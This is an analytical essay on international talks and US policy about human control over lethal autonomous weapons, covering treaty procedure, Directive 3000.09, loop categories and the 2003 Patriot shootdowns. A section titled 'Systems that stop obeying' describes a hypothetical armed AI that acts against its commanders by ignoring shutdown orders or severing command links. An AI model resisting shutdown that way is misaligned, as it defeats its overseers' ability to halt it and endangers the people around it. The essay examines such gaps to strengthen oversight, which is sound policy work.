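# Meaningful human control in international negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons

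## The treaty, the law and the phrase "meaningful human control"

Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence each use of force enough to be answerable for it. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss what rules these weapons need. The weapons are called lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, in the meeting documents. No treaty defines meaningful human control, and some governments object to the phrase itself.

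The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. How its members make decisions explains much of the wording the Geneva talks have produced.

### A framework and five protocols

The main text of the CCW sets out how states join, amend and leave the treaty. The restrictions on particular weapons are in separate protocols, of which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five. Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Protocol II, amended in 1996, allows anti-personnel mines that neither destroy nor deactivate themselves only in fenced, marked and monitored areas. Protocol III forbids attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons, and Protocol V covers unexploded and abandoned munitions left after a war. Protocol IV bans lasers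 designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon.

A state that joins the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* must accept at least two of its protocols under Article 4 and may add others later. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* counted 128 states parties in March 2025, of which 111 had accepted the ban on blinding lasers and 99 the protocol on explosive remnants of war. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and only for those that consent. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore not bind a government that declined it, even if that government had taken part in all the negotiations.

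Any state party may propose a new protocol, and a majority of at least eighteen parties can call a conference to consider it. States parties can also bring proposals to the review conferences, which meet every five years. The sixth met in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026. Between review conferences, an annual meeting of states parties sets the programme of work.

A majority can start this process, but states adopt protocols by consensus. Article 8 provides only that a conference "may agree" on a protocol, and the CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contain no voting rule, just a reference back to Article 8. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define consensus as the absence of formal objection, which is less than unanimity. A single state can therefore block a protocol by objecting, but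 a state that dislikes much of a text can also let it pass and put its reservations on record. In some UN forums, governments have let a document through while "dissociating" themselves from particular paragraphs.

Some states, Mexico most vocally, therefore call consensus a veto. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the consensus rule for the result of the 2021 Review Conference, where a few countries prevented progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons. States can also withhold consensus over matters other than weapons. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only in return for restrictions on observers, so the annual meeting had to proceed informally, as Varella (2024) recounted in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, can decide by vote instead. It voted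 on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted at its eightieth session.

There is still a serious case for the consensus rule. Arms control touches national security, and Ebo and Prizeman attribute the preference for consensus to the legitimacy it confers, since many governments think that only a text nobody opposed will be credible and workable. If a majority pushed through a protocol against the states that build autonomous weapons, it would bind none of those states unless they chose to join. The drawback is that a word one government cannot accept tends to drop out, while words that every delegation has once accepted become "agreed language", which later negotiators can reuse without a fresh fight. Diplomats can therefore argue for years over an adjective like "meaningful".

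### What the law of war already requires

With or without a new protocol, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Suppose a commander learns that the enemy has parked a rocket launcher beside a barn at the edge of a village. Under the rule of distinction, she may aim at the launcher but not at the barn or the villagers. Under the rule of proportionality, she must hold fire if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage of destroying the launcher at that time, as it may well be if forty people are sheltering in the barn. Under the rule of precautions, she must verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that spare the villagers, and call off the attack if a school bus pulls up. These rules are set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977),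 chiefly in Articles 51, 52 and 57.

Article 36 of the same protocol applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few explain how. By April 2016, six states had outlined their procedures in the Geneva talks, according to a briefing paper by Article 36 (2016), a British non-governmental organisation that shares its name with the provision.

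In a background paper for the same meeting, Article 36 (2016) argued that the law of attack already presupposes some human control. The law addresses people, requiring "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and refrain if the harm would be excessive. They must judge a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. So a machine may not move from one attack to the next unless a human has judged each one and can act on that judgement.

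The weak point is the word "attack". One attack can lawfully include several strikes on several objects, and the group concedes that existing law sets no very narrow limit. If "an attack" came to mean a week of finding and striking targets across a province, a single decision at the outset would cover every strike that followed. The group fears that the term will broaden in this way. It doubts that national reviews are enough for the same reason, since a review would test the weapon against a definition of "attack" that use of the weapon was helping to broaden.

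Article 57 bears directly on halting an attack, because it obliges commanders to cancel or suspend one in certain circumstances. But it does not set rules for how weapons are designed. Armed forces around the world use missiles that nobody can recall after launch, and few people think this alone makes them unlawful.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that weapon systems would "always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less definite. In a 2011 note, the ministry had said it was "only a small technical step" from existing practice to an unmanned aircraft that fired based on its own sensor data, and that this would be legal as long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, compared the promise with the doctrine.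 The group pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. It asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

The paper named three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given object has been suggested as a target, and what the weapon will do there. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The paper described its list as incomplete, and none of the three requirements concerned stopping an attack already under way.

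Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the case for the phrase to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. The word "meaningful" distinguishes substantive control from this kind of button-pressing.

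Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) illustrated how control might work in practice with a weapon that armies already own, the sensor-fused artillery shell. A commander chooses an area, and the shell's sensors search it for something that matches a set pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The weapon strikes the first match, but a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. The commander keeps control because the area is small and the search is short, so she can know what else is there. If the area is larger or the search longer, her knowledge becomes less reliable, even if the shell works perfectly.

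By 2016 Article 36 had expanded its list to four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action, with "a potential for timely intervention"; and a framework of accountability. It wrote that for a system that operates over a longer period, some capacity to intervene, for instance to end its independent operation, "may be necessary". In August 2019 it took a different approach, based on what it called target profiles, the conditions under which a system applies force. For a typical anti-personnel mine, the profile is a weight of more than about ten kilograms on the fuse, whether the weight is a soldier, a child or a goat. Article 36 proposed a ban on systems that target people, on systems whose profiles nobody can effectively understand, and on systems that could change their own profiles after activation, which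 is one way a commander could lose control of a weapon.

As the phrase spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) applied the phrase to selecting and engaging targets.

### Tracking and tracing

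The most developed theory of meaningful human control is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They drew on work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had proposed two tests of whether people are responsible for an action: the mechanism behind it must respond to reasons, and it must be their own. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to help a stranger fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon, with its operators and interfaces, as part of the mechanism through which humans act, and they derive one necessary condition of control from each test.

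The tracking condition requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They make this precise using Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which depends on what would happen if the facts were different. The system must detect children at the target if there are any and detect none if there are none, and its behaviour must change if the commander's reasons change. A good record so far does not show that a system meets this condition. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but was found to be detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A weapon that had hit only tanks in trials could also be relying on an irrelevant feature.

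The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for it. If the programmers know the machine's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, no one person meets both requirements. On this theory, the weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody meant any harm.

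The theory does not require, as many campaigners do, that an operator approve each attack shortly before it happens, although its authors thought the systems of 2018 could not track the reasoning that IHL demands. It also leaves open whose reasons a system must track. A system may qualify without following its operator in every circumstance, provided it sufficiently tracks the reasons of other relevant humans, such as designers or legislators. A weapon that tracked its commander's reasons would stop when she had good reason to stop it, but one whose designers had deliberately built it to disregard her order in certain situations might still qualify. The theory's two conditions were designed to secure responsibility, not to guarantee that a stop command works.

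### Why some states resist the phrase

The most common complaint about the phrase is that it is vague. Article 36 replied in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states spelled out the elements, and it suspected that some governments disliked the phrase partly because no government had coined it. The reply is fair, but the adjectives are not interchangeable, because "appropriate" lets each state decide, case by case, what the control must be appropriate to. Britain, for example, settled on "context-appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed this wording for recognising that there is a line, but criticised its lack of detail.

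A weightier objection concerns weapons already in service. Scharre, who had helped shape US policy on the subject at the Pentagon, argued in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) that some proposed minimum standards demand far more control than humans have over ordinary homing missiles. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on a computer's reading of radar data, never sees the target and in many cases cannot call the missile back. Nobody currently objects to such weapons, and in Scharre's view a standard that they fail does not capture what is new about autonomous ones. This is an objection to demanding requirements more than to the phrase itself, which could be defined by looser ones. But it explains why a government with a large arsenal would be wary of agreeing to the phrase before seeing the requirements.

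Other governments see no gap in the law. Britain held in 2013 that existing IHL was enough to regulate weapons that choose and engage targets by themselves, so no new treaty was needed.

### The talks from 2014 to 2023

In 2013 the CCW's states parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all states parties, which first met in November 2017. By 2018, according to the chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, four options were under discussion: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further talks on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures.

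The group could not choose among them, but it agreed on principles. It drew up ten in 2018 and added one in 2019, and the annual meeting of states parties endorsed all eleven that year. Under these principles, IHL continues to apply to these weapons, humans retain responsibility for decisions on their use, and risk assessment is part of design, testing and deployment. The 2019 principle is that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use complies with international law. The group's 2019 report also called human judgement "essential". Every delegation could accept the terms "responsibility", "judgement" and "interaction", which left the amount of control unspecified.

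The group ended its 2020 and 2021 rounds without agreed conclusions, and its 2022 report did little more than restate the responsibilities of states and commanders. In 2023 it went further and agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. By then more than 100 states had called for a binding instrument, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. In November 2023 the states parties gave the group a new mandate, reproduced in the CCW's *Final report* (2025), to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference, preferably finishing before the end of 2025. The elements could become a treaty or a declaration, so states for and against a treaty could both accept the mandate.

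### Systems that stop obeying

Most of this debate assumes that a weapon will either do what it was built and told to do or break down. A third possibility is a defecting system, an armed AI system that acts against the people authorised to command it and does not accept their orders to stop. This definition is based only on behaviour, so it applies whether or not a machine can want anything.

A malfunctioning weapon does not adapt to its crew's efforts to stop it, whereas a defecting system may work against them, for example by ignoring the shutdown command or cutting the link that carries it. When a missile-defence battery misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a threat, its crew may, as Scharre observed, learn of the fault only after a wrong engagement, but they can then intervene and shut the battery down, unless the fault has also disabled the switch. An unlawful weapon is not necessarily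 a defecting one either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who gains an advantage by using a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack is a crime for which she could be prosecuted, but she could also call it off. The weapon has carried out her intention, and on their account it is under meaningful human control.

Does any wording that states have agreed on require them to ensure that humans can halt armed systems that stop obeying the people authorised to command them? Would a weapon that met that wording actually stop?

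## In, on and out of the loop: the categories of the US directive

The United States was the first government to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive binds only the US armed forces, but American diplomats have used its central phrase in the Geneva negotiations. It also deals directly with switching off systems that behave in unintended ways.

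In the same month, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard law clinic, sorted robotic weapons by the place of the human in the "loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds a target, selects it and fires. These terms do not come from the directive, though people often use them as if they did. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it never uses the words "human in the loop". But the two vocabularies roughly correspond, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for US legislators, pairs them as follows.

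| Position of the human | Definition by Human Rights Watch | Category in the directive | Definition in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects targets and delivers force only on a human command | Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | Selects targets and delivers force while a human oversees it and can override it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but operators can intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable |
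| Out of the loop | Selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction | Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |

The directive's categories match the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" only loosely. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human action after activation, even if a human could still step in, so operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon rather than a separate class. Human Rights Watch also grouped some on-the-loop weapons with out-of-the-loop ones, calling them "fully autonomous" if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The directive's semi-autonomous category is also wider than "in the loop" suggests, because it includes fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target by themselves after launch.

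A weapon can also change category when its operator changes its mode. Sailors normally control the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected ships against missiles since 1980, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* calls the Pentagon's definitions imprecise because many existing weapons meet several of them, depending on the mode they run in.

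### One drone attack, three arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a drone takes off at 10:00 to attack armoured vehicles in a valley. It carries one small missile, which nobody can recall after release. At 10:24 the drone's camera detects an armoured vehicle, and at 10:25 an ambulance pulls up beside it.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends its pictures to an operator and waits for her approval. If she does nothing, or if the radio link fails, there is no attack. Once she presses the button to approve it, the missile flies for perhaps twenty seconds, during which she cannot intervene.

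With a human on the loop, the drone alerts its operator that it will fire in ten seconds. She can again stop the attack until the missile is released, but now she has to notice the ambulance, decide and get an order through within those ten seconds. If she is looking at another screen, or if the enemy is jamming the link, the drone fires. Engineers could program it to hold fire whenever it loses contact, but then any enemy with a jammer could keep it from firing.

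With the human out of the loop, the commander could last intervene at 10:00, when she activated the drone. She may have chosen the valley carefully and limited the search to half an hour, but if an ambulance arrives at 10:25, only the drone's software can prevent an attack on it.

Suppose the operator instead picks out a particular column of tanks on a reconnaissance photograph at 10:00 and sends the drone to attack it, with no radio contact after take-off. Because a human has selected the target group, the directive classes the drone as semi-autonomous, and the usual pairing puts her "in the loop". Yet she cannot stop the attack after 10:00, just as she could not with the out-of-the-loop drone. The directive separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who chose the target, regardless of how long anyone has to reconsider.

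Even who chose the target can be unclear. The 2023 revision defined a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excluded general classes, such as every tank of a certain model. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition of the directive, considered this the most significant clarification in the revision. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm may then search for individual tanks believed to have belonged to the formation, it is relying on an outdated human choice and doing something very close to what the directive calls autonomous targeting.

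### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's general standard is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this wording in 2023. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Human judgment means that humans take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it does not require manual control.

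Horowitz illustrated the point with an air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise its target and flies where radio contact is impossible. A commander authorises the use of force, a pilot launches the missile, and after that nobody can overrule it. In his view the commander and the pilot have both exercised human judgment, so the missile meets the standard. By the same reasoning, he held that a commander who sent out a future uncrewed aircraft to shoot down enemy bombers would be responsible for it. He was more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would probably need closer oversight and narrower missions because it would meet such varied situations on the ground.

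In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, generalised this reading. He held that a weapon meets the standard as long as its attack is part of a sequence of actions that a human deliberately began to carry out a lawful attack. He considered it optional to keep a human in or on the loop after that. His main example is the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It glides over a group of vehicles and releases forty small munitions, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle by itself within seconds. Approving or aborting every strike would require forty operators, each watching one munition. Work feared that a blanket requirement for such supervision would drive commanders back to unguided bombs, which kill more bystanders.

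This is a good argument against supervising every step of an attack that lasts seconds, but it is much weaker for a weapon that searches for half an hour. Work describes one such weapon, a small flying munition called LOCAAS, which could travel 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it, because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search grew longer or wider. A data link would have let a human check each target, but it would also have raised the price and given the enemy something to attack.

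The United States has made a firmer promise for nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end their use. For other weapons, the government has preferred a standard with no fixed minimum level of human judgment. A commander who can still call off the imagined attack at 10:25 meets that standard, and so does one whose last decision was at 10:00, provided the Pentagon considers that level appropriate.

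### Tests, reviews and off switches

The detailed rules are firmer than the general standard. Before the armed forces use an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, they must test it in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, including an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. The limit on area was new in 2023, and Scharre concluded that the Pentagon may not field weapons that are unbounded in time and space. The out-of-the-loop drone would therefore have to stop when its half-hour ran out.

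A built-in limit has the advantage of working without a radio link. But the weapon's own software normally has to enforce it, and the directive does not expressly require a separate mechanism to enforce the limit if the software fails to.

Other changes in 2023 made the testing rules less strict. Tests must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as it should, rather than "ensure" it, as the earlier version required. The directive defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, jamming, hacking and surprises on the battlefield, but commanders need only reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. A weapon that acted against its commanders' orders would also count as a failure, since it would not be performing as intended. But the specific protections are cybersecurity and anti-tamper devices, which keep outsiders from interfering with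 the weapon. The directive does not expressly call for a test of whether the weapon might resist being shut down, which would fit naturally in the analysis of emergent behaviour.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before use. At the second stage the officials must verify, among other things, that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles rather than against people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and since 2023 any one of the officials involved can ask for the waiver.

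Horowitz describes the review as a checklist of requirements that any weapon should meet, and he stresses that it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both descriptions are fair. The department that wants the weapon also makes the final decision on it.

One change to the exemptions affects how operators can stop a weapon. Under the 2012 version, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt from senior review only if people were stationed alongside it. As Scharre explained, they had physical control and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The revision dropped this condition, so a weapon that protects a base may now be located elsewhere on the network, and the armed forces may put a supervised weapon on an uncrewed ship without senior review. Operators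 must still be able to intervene, but they may have to do so over a data link. If the weapon's software stopped accepting commands, a sailor standing next to it might still be able to cut the power, but an operator a hundred kilometres away could not.

The directive also requires that a weapon's controls be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These rules cover semi-autonomous weapons too, including homing missiles that cannot be called back, so they can hardly require that operators be able to stop every weapon in flight. For such missiles, the deactivation procedures presumably apply only before launch.

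### The "governable" principle and the Political Declaration

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons. Under the last, "Governable", the department will design AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a way to halt a weapon that has begun to act against its commanders. The principle applies to unintended behavior whatever the cause, so it covers such a weapon as well as one with a software bug.

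The principle sets no time within which deactivation must take effect, and it does not require the off switch to work when the communications link is down or when the system resists. Nor does it specify that a human must hold the switch. The full sentence assigns the ability to deactivate to the "AI capabilities", so a weapon that could deactivate itself but that no human could deactivate might qualify. The principle is also hard to reconcile with a missile that uses AI and that nobody can overrule after launch, and the directive does not resolve this conflict.

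In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive only the senior review and its requirements, so the principle would still apply. But a waiver would remove the step in which senior officials check whether a new autonomous weapon is consistent with the principles.

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, whose first version repeated the Pentagon's sentence about deactivation almost word for word. The version that other governments began to endorse that November is looser. Under it, states should have appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and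 Russia had not.

The declaration is not legally binding, and it created no body to check what its endorsers do. A government that had endorsed it and fielded a weapon it could not switch off would be breaking a political promise that no court could enforce. In May 2025 Horowitz still presented the declaration, together with the directive, as a model for countries writing their own policies. The main US policy document of 2026 on military AI does not mention the declaration.

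### The order of June 2026

That policy document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June. It gave the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review after that. The government had still published no new version in late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan Jingjing, 2026), Xinhua's summary of a *Washington Post* article about American and Russian efforts to weaken the Geneva text. None appears to have been announced by early December. A 2023 law obliges the secretary to tell the defence committees of Congress, but not the public, about any change within 30 days. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can yet tell what the update will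 change.

The memorandum gives some indication of its direction by requiring AI systems for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could include switching a system off, but the definition does not mention this, so it is vaguer than the "governable" principle. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington privacy organisation EPIC, treats the whole document as a loosening of restraints.

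Where the memorandum does deal with disabling AI, it says that no company or adversary may have the power to disable a system on which the armed forces depend. The government can keep its own off switch under this rule. But the rule would prevent manufacturers from shutting systems down remotely, which could be a second way to halt weapons that had stopped obeying their operators. The military reason for the rule is obvious, since a supplier could otherwise disarm the forces in the middle of a war. The memorandum also says that the new directive should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The directive's drafters could use that phrase as the basis for an explicit rule about obeying stop orders.

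Noah Tan hopes the update will specify how narrowly an operator must define a target group. He also wants it to cover AI agents that plan operations and networks that spread autonomy across many machines, since definitions based only on the individual weapon may miss both.

### What the loop terms leave out

The loop terms have similar gaps. A supervisor is "on the loop" whether she has ten seconds to object or ten minutes. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The terms also don't cover what the operator knows. She is "in the loop" whether she studies live video of the valley for five minutes or presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her. They also don't specify how many drones one person may supervise at once, which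 could be one or forty.

It is also unclear which loop people mean. Horowitz notes that a human always authorises the mission at the level of the whole operation, even if nobody follows the individual missile. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law, makes a related point about the word "select". Armed forces choose targets by narrowing a pool of candidates in many steps. Even with an autonomous weapon, humans choose the category, such as enemy armoured vehicles, and the machine finds a particular vehicle that fits it. Sari therefore recommends describing how the operator and the system divide the work.

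He concludes that the legal duty to verify a target concerns the actual object under attack. If he is right, the commander of the drone launched at 10:00 cannot completely fulfil that duty when she activates the weapon, because no person or machine has found the vehicle yet. Human judgment at the start is then not enough by itself, and part of the verification has to take place at 10:24.

Work observed that after states endorsed the Geneva principles in 2019, the talks turned to the type and degree of human involvement. Words such as "judgement" and "control" suit that discussion better than the loop terms, because negotiators can attach conditions to them about duration, area, types of target and the operator's knowledge. They also avoid the objection about missiles already in service, which a rule requiring a human in or on the loop would face. The same objection led the US government to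 oppose "meaningful human control". Horowitz would drop the loop terms altogether because he thinks they imply a continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons lack.

The loop terms are still worth keeping because they record what happens if the human does nothing. When the operator in the valley is distracted or cut off, the in-the-loop drone holds its fire and the on-the-loop drone shoots, unless its designers have programmed it to wait for contact. "Appropriate human judgment" can describe either arrangement, as well as the drone that nobody has been able to stop since 10:00. The directive itself relies on this difference, since only the operator-supervised category includes in its definition a human power to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has failed. The Patriot air-defence system is an example, since its crew can let it run automatically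 and take back control. Horowitz is right that a commander who launches an unstoppable missile remains responsible for it, but her responsibility does not protect the ambulance crew. Negotiators who want a human to be able to call off the attack at 10:25 have to specify that separately, along with how much time she must have and how many weapons she may watch at once.

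## What human operators could stop in practice: Patriot missiles and AI-chosen targets

Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system are in the loop in its semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. They can also abort a missile in flight, so they have more chances to stop an attack than users of most missiles. Even so, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen, with people at the controls both times. More recently, armies have put intelligence officers in a similar position by asking them to approve targets that software proposes.

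### A Tornado over Kuwait

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a US Patriot battery detected it. The battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at the Patriot crew. The crew sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

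The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because they covered the many types available worldwide, though they could have been limited to the types Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

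The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats and done little work on recognising false alarms. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's 2016 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the battery as needing human approval for each engagement. The crew gave that approval, but apart from the IFF query, which also failed, almost everything they knew about the target came from the computer whose classification they were supposed to check.

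US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within their rules of engagement and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Nobody was disciplined. That seems fair to the crew, but it also means that the human check worked as the Army designed it.

### An order that released a missile

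After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They put the launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's research into operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the standby precaution failed on 2 April.

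On his account, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post, who only wanted to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near where the missile should have been, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

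Central Command's investigators gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). They found that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts disagree about whether the director meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the director gave the decisive order without realising it. If Central Command is right, the operators treated agreement between the two batteries as confirmation, even though batteries that run the same software can share a fault.

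There was still time to abort after the launch. Hawley reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not aborting, because it thought he had enough evidence by then. Hawley attributed this view to hindsight and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. Central Command eventually decided against any punishment. Neither account suggests that the Patriot would have failed to abort if ordered to, but the people who could have given the order did not know they had a reason to.

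The US Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval to be practical, so the restriction effectively took the Patriot out of the war. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

### Why supervision failed

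The Patriots had done their main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in ten thousand for a missile, the crews would have seen about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. Crews therefore had more reason to doubt a missile symbol in Iraq than they would in a mass missile attack, for which the largely automatic procedures were suitable. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

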